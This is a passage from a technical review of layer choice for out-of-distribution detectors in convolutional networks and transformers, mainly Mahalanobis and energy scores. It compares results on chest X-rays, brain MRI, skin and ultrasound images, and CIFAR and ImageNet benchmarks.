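Anthony and Kamnitsas then fitted Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of layer scores separately for each object. The weights that worked best for one object made detection of the other worse. A simplified example with two layers shows why. Their scores on ID scans are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Squares raise only the first layer's score, by 2, and rings raise only the second's by the same amount. The threshold is set so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of ID scans. Weights fitted on squares use only the first layer, so the detector catches 64% of squares but only 5% of rings. With equal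 weights it catches 41% of each, because the layer that doesn't respond still adds random variation to the sum.

### Pacemakers and unseen sex

The real shifts needed new labels because CheXpert has a single label for support devices, which groups pacemakers with catheters and other lines. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore sorted half of the frontal scans by hand into scans with no device, with some device, or definitely showing a pacemaker, and unclear cases.

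For the first task, they trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on scans without devices, and used scans with pacemakers as OOD data. For the second, they used only scans without devices, training on men's scans and using women's scans as OOD data. In both tasks, they split the ID scans five ways, training on 80% and testing on the remaining 20% each time. The table gives the average AUROC.

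| Detector | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis, oracle layer | 75.1% (module 51) | 76.4% (module 40) | 72.2% (module 44) | 76.3% (module 43) |

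At the penultimate layer, the Mahalanobis score did slightly worse than plain softmax confidence. At the oracle layer, the one that performs best on the test data, it scored 17 to 21 points higher than at the penultimate layer. Lee and colleagues' other refinement, a small change to the input pixels before scoring, added at most 1.8 points at the penultimate layer, even when the size of the change was tuned on OOD data.

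Removing the penultimate layer from the sum improved results in all four columns, by 6 to 7 points on ResNet18. When raw scores are summed, a layer with little signal and a large spread can hide the signal from other layers, as in the two-layer calculation above.

Even the oracle figures, which are an upper bound, are modest. At 75.1%, the detector wrongly ranks about one in four random pairs of a pacemaker scan and an ordinary scan, although a radiologist can spot a pacemaker at a glance. Some of the detectable difference may not come from the device, since people with pacemakers are on average older and more often have heart disease, which can also change how their chests look.

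The rise in AUROC after a ReLU, which the arithmetic of averaging predicts, appeared for the grey squares and for both real shifts.

### One detector per branch

Since no single weighting suited every shift, Anthony and Kamnitsas split the network into branches at the points where its feature maps shrink, which gives four branches in both networks. Each branch has its own detector:

$$D_b(x)=\sum_{\ell\in L_b}\frac{D_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

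Here $L_b$ is the set of modules in branch $b$, $D_\ell$ is the Mahalanobis score after module $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over the training images. Subtracting $m_\ell$ shifts every image's score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect a branch's AUROC. Dividing by $s_\ell$ does matter, because it gives each module the weight $1/s_\ell$. Computing these weights requires no OOD examples.

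| Shift and network | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, ResNet18 | 61.9% | 66.2% | 69.6% | 76.1% |
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | 60.4% | 60.3% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Unseen sex, VGG16 | 62.7% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 74.7% |
| Unseen sex, ResNet18, ReLU modules only, with adjusted input pixels | 64.9% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 71.4% |

On pacemakers with ResNet18, the last branch scored one point higher than the oracle layer. With VGG16, it did slightly worse than the oracle layer on both shifts. Using only the ReLU modules, the last branch scored 76.2% on pacemakers in both networks. Choosing the best of four branches is easier than choosing the best of several dozen modules, but it still requires some idea of what shift to expect.

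These results contradict the rule that early layers catch changes in appearance and late layers catch new classes. Scans with pacemakers and scans of women belong to the same two classes as the training scans, effusion and no effusion, so by this rule early layers should detect them best. Yet the first branch was the worst or close to it in every row, and detection peaked in the third or fourth branch. With VGG16, detection of both real shifts peaked in the deepest branch, but detection of the artificial squares did not.

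One possible reason is that ordinary chest X-rays already contain strong edges from the ribs, collarbones and outline of the heart. These vary from patient to patient, so one more bright edge would not be unusual in an early layer's features. The shape of a pacemaker with its leads might become unusual only in later layers, which respond to combinations of edges. A uniform grey patch is unusual in much simpler features. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also account for the difference between the squares and the pacemakers without relying on the type of shift. In their survey, Hong and colleagues class both implants and unseen patient groups as a change of cohort, but on ResNet18 detection of the two peaked in different branches.

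### Where the last stage loses the signal

On ResNet18, pacemaker detection fell from 75.1% at module 51 to 57.1% at the penultimate layer. If the modules are numbered in the order of a standard ResNet18's operations, module 51 is in the first of the last stage's two blocks, and module 44, the best for detecting unseen sex, is in the second block of the stage before. The drop in pacemaker detection therefore happens between the first block of the last stage and the end of that stage.

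The final averaging, which turns a grid of positions into one vector, can't be responsible here. Anthony and Kamnitsas average over positions at every module before they compute a score, so the vector they get after the last ReLU is already the penultimate feature vector, and the pooling and flattening that follow don't change it.

The number of channels can't explain the fall either. Every layer in the last stage of a ResNet18 has 512 channels, so the covariance matrix is the same size at module 51 and at the end, and it is estimated from the same scans. This is less clear for unseen sex, because module 44 is in a stage with 256 channels.

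Batch normalisation leaves the score unchanged, apart from rounding, so any larger change must come from the convolutions, the ReLUs or the additions. The second block's skip connection adds the block's input to the output of its convolutions. A shift that stood out in the input can disappear in the sum if the output of the convolutions varies a lot from scan to scan.

Alternatively, the pacemaker scans may stay as far out as before while new ID scans drift away from the class means, which would also lower the AUROC. Training pulls the features of the training scans tightly together at the end of the network, which makes the estimated variances small. If new ID scans scatter more widely, many of them will also have large Mahalanobis distances at the last layer. Either change could produce the published curves, which show only the AUROC at each module. Comparing the average scores of training,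 held-out and pacemaker scans at each module of the last two blocks would show which change occurred.

VGG16 is harder to analyse because, in its standard form, two fully connected layers with 4,096 units each follow the last convolution. In that form, the drop from 76.4% to 55.8% on pacemakers coincides with an eightfold increase in dimension as well as two more rounds of mixing, so the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix may contribute.

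### Four thresholds instead of one

Four detectors need four thresholds, and their false alarms add up. If each detector accepts 95% of ID scans and they err independently, only about 81% of ID scans pass all four. To accept 95% overall, each would have to accept about 98.7%.

Separate detectors can still be worthwhile despite this drawback. In the two-layer calculation, suppose the system rejects a scan when either layer's score exceeds its own threshold, with the thresholds set so that it rejects 5% of ID scans. It then detects 53% of both squares and rings, while the equal-weight sum detects 41%. The sum does better when a shift affects both layers: if a third object raised both scores by 1, the sum would detect it in 41% of scans and the pair of detectors in 31%. Separate detectors therefore help only to the extent that real shifts concentrate at particular depths.

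Anthony and Kamnitsas tried this with the ResNet18 trained on men's scans. The system had to detect two shifts at once, pacemakers and female patients. It rejected a scan if any branch's detector did, and they chose the four thresholds by grid search. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Both shifts | Unseen sex | Pacemakers |
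|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, without the penultimate layer | 67.64% | 64.63% | 70.37% |
| Sum with tuned weights | 68.14% | 64.89% | 70.90% |
| Four branch detectors, ReLU modules only | 71.40% | 67.26% | 75.16% |

Tuning the weights gained half a point over equal weights, and using four detectors gained another three points. But Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the thresholds on the same shifts they tested on, and the four-detector system had four thresholds to fit, while each sum had one. They say that 71.40% is what the design could achieve with perfect knowledge of the shifts. How to set the thresholds without that knowledge remained an open question.

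### Rulers on skin and annotations on ultrasound

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Anthony and Kamnitsas moved to skin photographs (D7P) and breast ultrasound images (BreastMNIST). They trained ResNet18 and VGG16 on images without rulers or drawn-on annotations, and used 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations as OOD data.

They cited the earlier results as evidence that early layers detect objects such as rulers best, and did not repeat the sweep. They therefore computed the Mahalanobis score after module 5, near the input, and the branch score on the first branch. Extending the findings on squares this way is reasonable, though the pacemaker results support the opposite choice.

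| Detector | Rulers, ResNet18 | Rulers, VGG16 | Annotations, ResNet18 | Annotations, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3% | 51.9% | 55.8% | 52.4% |
| Mahalanobis, module 5 | 76.9% | 72.5% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Mahalanobis, first branch | 80.7% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, module 5 | 70.2% | 60.5% | 62.7% | 52.7% |

An early layer clearly works for these shifts, and softmax confidence doesn't. The study gives no detection results for later layers, so we don't know whether one would have worked better. The differences between module 5 and the first branch are also small given the amount of data. The ultrasound test has only about 55 ID images, so an AUROC near 77% has a standard error of three or four points.

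The relative Mahalanobis score did worse than the ordinary one in all four columns, probably partly because of the layer at which it was computed. The relative score subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class mean. Layers close to the input barely separate the classes, so the two distances are nearly equal and the subtraction removes most of the signal along with the background variation. The relative score was designed for late layers and can make detection worse at early ones.

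### Rejecting the wrong kind of X-ray

In an earlier chest X-ray study, a layer in the middle of the network worked best. Çallı and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect emphysema, a lung disease, on 38,353 frontal chest X-rays. At each of five depths, they fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all these scans, without using the class labels. As OOD data they collected 14,821 X-rays from their own institute: side views of the chest, other body parts such as heads and legs, and frontal scans that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. In separating these from 21,176 held-out frontal scans, Mahalanobis distance at the third depth, with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, reached an AUROC of 99%, compared with 80% for softmax confidence. Performance rose up to the third depth and fell after it.

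The estimation problem is unlikely to explain the fall, since 38,353 scans are plenty to estimate a covariance matrix of even 2,048 channels. Çallı and colleagues suggest that a trained network first encodes its input and then decodes that encoding to solve the task, and that the third depth is the last layer of the encoding part. If so, a single layer should describe the input best, whatever the shift. The later sweep on CheXpert is evidence against this, because detection of squares, rings, pacemakers and unseen sex peaked at different depths in the same type of network.

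The 99% may also partly reflect differences in how the two sources process their scans, because all the OOD images came from one hospital and all the ID images from a public dataset. Çallı and colleagues name the difference in sources as a limitation. The errors suggest that anatomy played some part too, since side views of the chest, the OOD images most similar to the frontal ID scans, were the hardest to reject, with 90% caught. The frontal scans that the detector wrongly rejected included many with poor framing, artefacts or foreign objects.

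### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel or voxel (a 3D pixel) instead of the whole image. Most have an encoder that shrinks the image to a small, deep feature map, called the bottleneck, and a decoder that expands it. Researchers usually compute the Mahalanobis distance at the bottleneck, as in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) and the liver segmentation study in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

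Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) tested the choice of layer on brain scans in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*. They trained six segmentation networks to outline tumours in T1-weighted MRI scans from 651 patients, and fitted the detectors on 200 more. Their 20 OOD datasets held 7,796 scans in four groups. Transformations were artificial faults such as noise, motion or a brain cut in half. Modality shifts were CT scans or other types of MRI, and diagnosis shifts were scans of brains with other diseases or none. The far-OOD group contained scans of abdomens and lower spines.

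They compared two ways of using the distance. The first pools the bottleneck features only until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain, so that some information about position survives. The second is a later version of Çallı and colleagues' method, which averages each channel over the whole scan, fits one Gaussian per convolutional layer, and takes the mean of all the layer scores. They also built a hybrid that uses the first kind of pooling at every layer. These are the AUROCs for the Attention U-Net, the network that segmented tumours best:

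| Group of shifts | Bottleneck only, partial pooling | All layers, partial pooling | All layers, full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Modality | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Diagnosis | 28% | 58% | 92% |
| Far-OOD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 20 datasets | 79% | 86% | 95% |

The 28% in the diagnosis row is far below guessing. On healthy brains the bottleneck score fell to 12%, so it ranked most of them as more familiar than the tumour scans it was meant to accept. The bottleneck did separate the two groups, since reversing the score would have given 88%, but it placed healthy brains closer to the centre of the training data. This may be because the position and size of the tumour cause much of the variation at the bottleneck, so a brain without one has unremarkable features there. With all layers and full pooling, the score on the same healthy brains was 97%.

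Over all 20 datasets, adding layers raised the AUROC by 7 points, and switching from partial to full pooling raised it by another 9. The pooling may matter this much because there were few scans. A covariance matrix fitted on 200 scans has variance in at most 199 directions, while partial pooling keeps up to 10,000 numbers per layer. How the detector treats the remaining directions depends on the software. Full pooling keeps only one number per channel, so a few hundred scans give a much better estimate of the covariance. Lambert and colleagues did not publish a score for each layer, so we can't tell from their experiment which layers helped.

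Using more layers did not help with every fault. With partial pooling, the bottleneck alone did better than all layers on ghosting (88% against 85%) and motion (76% against 71%). Averaging over layers did better on simulated noise (100% against 80%).

A control group of 74 tumour scans from another hospital tested whether the detectors were oversensitive. The network segmented these scans as well as its own test scans, so a good detector should not flag them and should have an AUROC near 50%. All three versions of the Mahalanobis score were close to this, at 40% to 45%. Another detector, which compares the singular values of the feature maps, went from 56% to 84% on the control group when Lambert and colleagues extended it from one layer to all of them. Its overall AUROC also rose, from 84% to 93%, so it had become better at finding real problems but also more likely to flag a harmless change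 of hospital.

The choice of network mattered almost as much as the choice of layers. The score with all layers and full pooling reached 95% on the Attention U-Net but 86% on the V-Net. Lambert and colleagues suspect that some designs are more prone to feature collapse. But for the Mahalanobis score, adding layers improved the overall result in all six networks.

### Tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans

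Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same pattern in more kinds of image, though mostly by combining layers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* fitted weights to the Mahalanobis scores of four successive blocks of a ResNet, using one OOD dataset at a time. The fitted weights were largest for the shallow blocks on microscope slides of tissue and for the intermediate blocks on endoscopy videos. The preferred depth varied, as in the CheXpert results, but fitted weights are a rough guide to how useful each layer is, because neighbouring blocks have correlated scores and logistic regression can shift weight between them with little effect on the result.

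Early layers also seem to work best for tissue slides with other methods. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses medical models trained on images with text and a score other than the Mahalanobis distance, and reports the best results in early layers for slides and in middle layers for brain MRI. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, attributes the top performance of a multi-layer Mahalanobis score to its early layers, where changes in edges, shapes and colours are more likely to appear. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) also uses several depths of the network, but builds its score from maps of the image regions that drive each prediction.

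The colour of a slide depends on how the laboratory stains it. A network trained on slides from few laboratories will have seen little variation in colour, so its early layers should react strongly to a new stain. Chest X-rays have no colour, and their brightness and edges vary a lot between patients, which may be why the real shifts in CheXpert became detectable only later in the network. Neither comparison changes only the kind of image while keeping the network, task and detector fixed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

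## Layer-by-layer experiments on natural images with convolutional networks

The oldest layer sweep on ordinary photographs does not fit the early/late rule any better than the chest X-rays did. Lee and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at several of its blocks. The OOD data were Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes), scene photographs from LSUN, house numbers from SVHN, and CIFAR-10 images that the DeepFool attack had altered to fool the classifier. Features from lower blocks often did better than the final ones, and they give Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool as examples. The trends on a ResNet were similar.

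Tiny ImageNet and LSUN show objects and places that mostly have no CIFAR-10 label, so by the rule the late blocks should have detected them best. House numbers are also a new kind of object, but the examples don't include them. In a separate experiment with a 34-layer ResNet, the last layer alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9%, which suggests that it already handles them well. Adding the other layers raised the AUROC to 98.4%, but making a small change to the input pixels and still using only the last layer raised it almost as much, to 98.3%.

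Image resizing, rather than content, may explain the advantage of low blocks on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and researchers shrink the larger photographs in the other two sets to match. If the shrinking leaves fine texture that CIFAR-10 images don't have, an early layer can detect that texture instead of the new classes. The published curves can't show which explanation is correct.

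Lee and colleagues needed OOD images to draw these curves, but they could set the layer weights using adversarial images instead. How much this reduced detection depended on the training set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of LSUN images detected fell only from 98.9% to 98.1% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but from 90.9% to 56.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

### A single early layer as the detector

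A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* proposed using one well-chosen layer, without weighting layers. The detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training features and flags whatever falls outside it. Training the detector requires no OOD images, but the procedure uses them to choose the layer. It fits a detector at every layer, measures each one's error on a set of OOD images, and keeps the layer with the lowest error.

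The paper justifies this by arguing that the choice of OOD set hardly matters, since the thirteenth residual layer of a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 was best for every OOD set tested. But the best layer changed with the network and the training data. For the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, it was the ninth residual layer. For a VGG-16, it was the second convolutional layer with CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer with CIFAR-100. The paper calls all of these low-level layers, which is questionable for the ResNet-44. It has 21 residual blocks, so if the numbering counts blocks, the thirteenth is past the middle.

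For comparison, the Mahalanobis score was computed at the end of each network. All figures are AUROCs, and both detectors use the small change to the input pixels.

| Network and training data | OOD images | Mahalanobis, end of network | One-class detector, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 73.8% | 98.7% |
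| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 65.7% | 100% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 66.8% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |

In both ResNets, the Mahalanobis score at the end of the network detected house numbers well but Tiny ImageNet poorly. This matches Lee and colleagues, who give Tiny ImageNet, but not house numbers, as an example of a dataset that is easier to detect from low blocks. Detection of pure noise at the last layer also depended on the architecture. It was nearly perfect in the ResNets but poor in the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100.

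The two detectors use different layers, scores and pooling, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from depth. The one-class detector averages the absolute values of each channel, so responses to an edge don't cancel as they can in ordinary averaging before a ReLU. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the pooling. A Mahalanobis score at the thirteenth residual layer would have separated these effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

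### Why later comparisons kept only the last layer

*No True State-of-the-Art?* uses only the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis score, because fitting layer weights requires OOD images. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, also restricted their Mahalanobis baseline to the penultimate layer, for a fair comparison. Neither choice was based on that layer performing best in a layer sweep. The penultimate layer remains the usual choice in new variants such as *MahaVar*.

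*No True State-of-the-Art?* tests the penultimate layer alone, without any tuning on OOD images. With a ResNet-34 on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on 14 pairs and than ODIN, a sharpened version of softmax confidence, on 12. With a tenth of the training data, those counts fell to 7 and 3. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix.

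That explanation implies that an earlier layer should lose less to estimation error when there is little training data, though the study didn't test this. A ResNet-34 has 64 channels in its first stage and 512 at its last layer, so the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix grows from 2,080 to 131,328.

### The energy score at 42 layers

The most detailed sweep on CIFAR-10 uses a different score. Guglielmo and Masana took a ResNet18 and computed an energy score at each of 42 layers, counting convolutions, batch normalisations and fully connected layers separately. With $a_i$ for the activations at a layer and a temperature of 1, the energy is

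$$E_\ell(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{a_i}.$$

The energy has a clear meaning at the classifier's output, because the sum there is the denominator of the softmax formula. A low energy means at least one class has a high score, which is typical of familiar images. At a hidden layer, the formula is a convenient summary without that justification. The largest terms dominate the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest activation. For activations of 5, 1 and 0, it is −5.02.

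The best layers for detecting new classes were mostly late ones. The table compares the energy at the output with the energy at the best (oracle) hidden layer. The last three columns are for the combined scores described in the next subsection.

| OOD images | Output | Best hidden layer | All layers, Mahalanobis | All layers, nearest neighbours | All layers, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
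| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 66.0% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 92.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% |
| **Near-OOD average** | 87.58% | 90.25% | 66.53% | 85.09% | 81.77% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.3% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| House numbers | 91.8% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 89.3% | 92.1% | 63.7% | 86.0% | 83.3% |
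| **Far-OOD average** | 91.21% | 96.00% | 87.59% | 88.98% | 86.24% |

The gain from the best hidden layer was smallest on CIFAR-100, at 1.9 points, and largest on house numbers, at 6.7. CIFAR-100 comes from the same larger collection of images as CIFAR-10, so its photographs differ from CIFAR-10's in content but hardly at all in processing. The gain was 3.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, whose images were processed differently. This fits the suspicion that some of the benefit of hidden layers on "new class" datasets comes from how the images look.

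The gains shrink or reverse elsewhere. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer reached 71.6% on near-OOD data, against 80.9% for the output. The oracle can lose to the output because it chooses only among hidden layers. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the oracle gained 3.2 points on near-OOD data and 0.3 on far-OOD data. With EfficientNet-B7, it gained 20 points on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K and lost 10 for CIFAR-10. Guglielmo and Masana say that the exceptions are near-OOD cases, but their oracle also lost on far-OOD data for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, scoring 76.1% against 90.9% for the output.

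The experiment is limited evidence about the Mahalanobis score because the energy ignores class means and covariances, and can rank images quite differently. In the two-channel example from the beginning, class A is centred at (0, 0), P is at (1, 1) and Q is at (1, −1). The Mahalanobis score is 0 at the centre, 1.05 for P and 20 for Q, while the energies are −0.69, −1.69 and −1.13. The energies don't reproduce the Mahalanobis ranking in either direction. If high energy counts as unfamiliar, the centre of class A is the most unfamiliar point, and if low energy does, P is more unfamiliar than Q.

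The other limit is this choice of direction. At some layers, OOD images had lower energy than ID images, the reverse of the expected order. Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction gave the better result, which turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%. In practice, a detector's direction must be fixed before any OOD data is available. They don't say whether they fixed the direction once per layer or separately for each OOD dataset. If a layer scores 80% on one dataset and 20% on another, choosing the direction each time gives an average of 80%, while a fixed direction gives 50%. The Mahalanobis score has a fixed direction, though its AUROC can also fall below 50%, as it did on healthy brains at the bottleneck of a segmentation network.

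### Combining the 42 energies

Since the best layer varied, Guglielmo and Masana also tried combining all the layers without knowing the OOD data. Each image gives a list of energies, one per layer, and they scored how unusual that list was compared with the lists for the training images. They used three scores: the Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the nearest training lists, and the error of a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it.

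On average, none of the three versions beat the output energy alone. The paper credits the nearest-neighbour version with improvements on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but in its table the Mahalanobis version improves on the output energy for those three sets, and the nearest-neighbour version does worse than the output energy on every set. All three versions did better on average than the published figures for Lee and colleagues' detector with all layers.

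The Mahalanobis version is the most informative about layers. It did very well on digits, house numbers and textures, which look unlike photographs of objects. It did poorly on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and scenes, which are ordinary photographs with new content. The benchmark classifies scenes as far-OOD, but the results for scenes here were similar to those for the near-OOD sets.

Combining 42 layers can hide a signal that appears in only one of them. Suppose the energies are uncorrelated and Gaussian, and a new class raises just one of them by two standard deviations. A detector that uses only that layer has an AUROC of 92%. In the Mahalanobis distance over all 42 layers, the shift adds an average of 4 to a squared distance that otherwise averages 42 with a standard deviation of about 9, and the AUROC falls to about 62%. Images that look odd throughout the network don't have this problem,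 because they add to the distance at many layers.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, built nearly the same detector and found the same pattern. They record only the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, then compute a Mahalanobis distance over the resulting list, with one mean for all the training images and no class labels. Since the energy of a layer is close to minus its largest activation, the two lists hold similar information. Their distance was accurate on many far-OOD tasks but unsatisfactory on near-OOD ones. They therefore added a nearest-neighbour score from the penultimate layer, arguing that the extreme values keep information from all depths while the penultimate features keep the most abstract information. The combination works best when the two parts use different features.

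### Corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. It is a pure covariate shift. Averaged over the corruptions, several layers throughout Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet18 beat the output, and they single out the initial layers as good candidates. The best hidden layer beat the output on all 19. Averaging their results within the four usual groups of corruptions gives:

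| Corruptions | Energy at the output | Energy at the best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (4 kinds) | 85.9% | 99.5% |
| Blur (5 kinds) | 83.1% | 94.9% |
| Weather and brightness (5 kinds) | 69.5% | 90.1% |
| Digital, such as contrast and JPEG compression (5 kinds) | 75.3% | 92.1% |

Changes in brightness were the hardest to detect. The output scored 56.5%, close to chance, and the best hidden layer scored 83.0%, the lowest of the 19 oracle results. Ordinary photographs vary a lot in brightness, so a somewhat brighter one is not unusual at any layer, whereas pixel noise is rare in the training set.

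Because the oracle picks the layer separately for each corruption, these figures don't show whether one early layer would work for all of them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* gives reason to doubt it. The paper argues that blur mainly disturbs low-level features and that elastic transformations, which warp the image, disturb higher-level ones. In its experiments, the layers that best separated ID from OOD images changed with the type of corruption. Its method therefore averages the scores of several layers, using distances to prototypes that are updated during testing instead of a Mahalanobis score.

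Guglielmo and Masana also tried training the hidden layers to give low energy to CIFAR-10 images and high energy to ImageNet photographs. This raised far-OOD detection to 98.5%, from 90.4% for the best hidden layer of an ordinary network, but lowered classification accuracy by four points. It was unreliable on corrupted images, doing worse than the output of an ordinary network for Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, motion blur and zoom blur.

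### How much of this carries over to the Mahalanobis score

No experiment seems to have computed the Mahalanobis score layer by layer on CIFAR-10-C or its ImageNet counterpart, with separate results for each corruption type and severity. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) comes closest. It ran Lee and colleagues' detector on all 19 corruptions at all five severities, as a baseline for a gradient-based method. In many cases the AUROC was too close to 100% to separate the two methods. Results varied more with severity on a second dataset, of corrupted traffic signs. The experiment shows that the Mahalanobis score can detect these corruptions, but not at which depth.

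Results need to be broken down by severity because the score can rise steeply with it. The shift that noise causes in a pooled channel after a ReLU can be proportional to the noise level, and the excess squared distance then grows with the square of that level. If mild noise adds 8 to the squared distance at a layer with 64 Gaussian channels, the AUROC is about 68%. Doubling the noise raises the added distance to 32 and the AUROC to about 95%. An average over five severities can hide a layer's failure at mild levels, where detection is hardest.

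Results with other scores are a weak guide to what a layer-by-layer sweep with Mahalanobis distance would find, and they don't all agree. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares distances between training and test images of under-represented groups in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The distances grew more at the penultimate layer than at intermediate ones, so the penultimate layer was more sensitive to this shift, which leaves the classes unchanged. The paper reports similar results for changes to the input images. But it uses plain distances, which don't account for how much the training data vary in each direction. A small displacement at an intermediate layer could still be many standard deviations long in a direction where the training images barely vary.

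The Mahalanobis score assumes that features are Gaussian, but Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, see no reason why this should hold exactly in the middle of a network. They replaced the Gaussian at each layer with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can represent more complicated distributions. The flow starts as a linear map equivalent to the Mahalanobis score, and training adds nonlinear corrections. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with all settings tuned without OOD images, this raised the share of LSUN images detected from 38.4% to 70.4%. A middle layer that separates OOD images poorly under the Mahalanobis score may therefore separate them well under a more flexible one.

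The natural-image evidence suggests that the last layer of a convolutional network is often not the best one for the Mahalanobis score. Besides Lee and colleagues' sweep, *TrustMix* reports that adding intermediate features improved the OOD signal in deeper networks, though it used stages from VGG-16 and DenseNet-169 together and did not rank them. For photographs, the evidence for the rule that early layers are better for detecting corruptions comes from the energy score. The rule is plausible for the Mahalanobis score because averaging after a ReLU turns noise into a shift of the mean, and because early layers detected grey squares on chest X-rays. The rule that late layers are better for detecting new classes has weaker support. It holds on average for the energy score on CIFAR-10, but Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis scores worked better in lower blocks on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and nobody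 has established whether those blocks were responding to the new classes or to the resizing.

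## Layer-by-layer experiments with transformers, on images and text

In a convolutional network, the features and the number of channels usually both change with depth, so a layer sweep can't easily separate the two effects. A transformer has the same number of channels at every layer, so sweeps on transformers should better isolate the effect of depth. But most of the published ones use a score other than the Mahalanobis distance, and their results conflict on whether the last layer is best.

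### Width, residual connections and tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens (square patches of an image, or words and parts of words in a text) and computes a feature vector for each. Every block updates the vectors, first with attention, which combines information across tokens, and then with a small network applied to each token separately. The vectors keep the same length throughout, 768 numbers in a ViT-B. An ordinary image therefore has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of 768 from its class mean at every block, with a standard deviation of about 39 if the features are Gaussian. The covariance matrix also has the same size at every block, so it is about as hard to estimate early as late. When one block of a ViT-B detects a shift that another misses, the length of the vectors can't be the reason.

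Each block adds its output to its input:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+g_\ell(h_\ell).$$

As in a ResNet, variation that a block adds can hide a shift already present in its input. Suppose an unfamiliar image lies five standard deviations from the mean along one direction, which adds 25 to its squared distance. If the block adds variation along that direction that is uncorrelated with the existing features and has three times their variance, the total variance quadruples and the 25 shrinks to 6.25.

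The Mahalanobis score needs one vector per input, but a transformer layer outputs one per token. The two common solutions are to average over the tokens or to use the class token, an extra token that many vision transformers and text encoders pass to the classifier. At the input, the class token is identical for every image, so it can't distinguish them. It becomes informative only as attention copies information into it from the patches, whereas the average over the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 reflects an image's colours from the start. Early blocks may therefore look worse in a sweep that uses class tokens than in one that uses averages.

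Averaging causes a different problem in text. If token vectors varied independently, an average over 10 tokens would have ten times the variance of an average over 100. Short texts would then lie farther from the centre than long ones regardless of content, so a detector that seems to pick out unusual content might only be measuring length.

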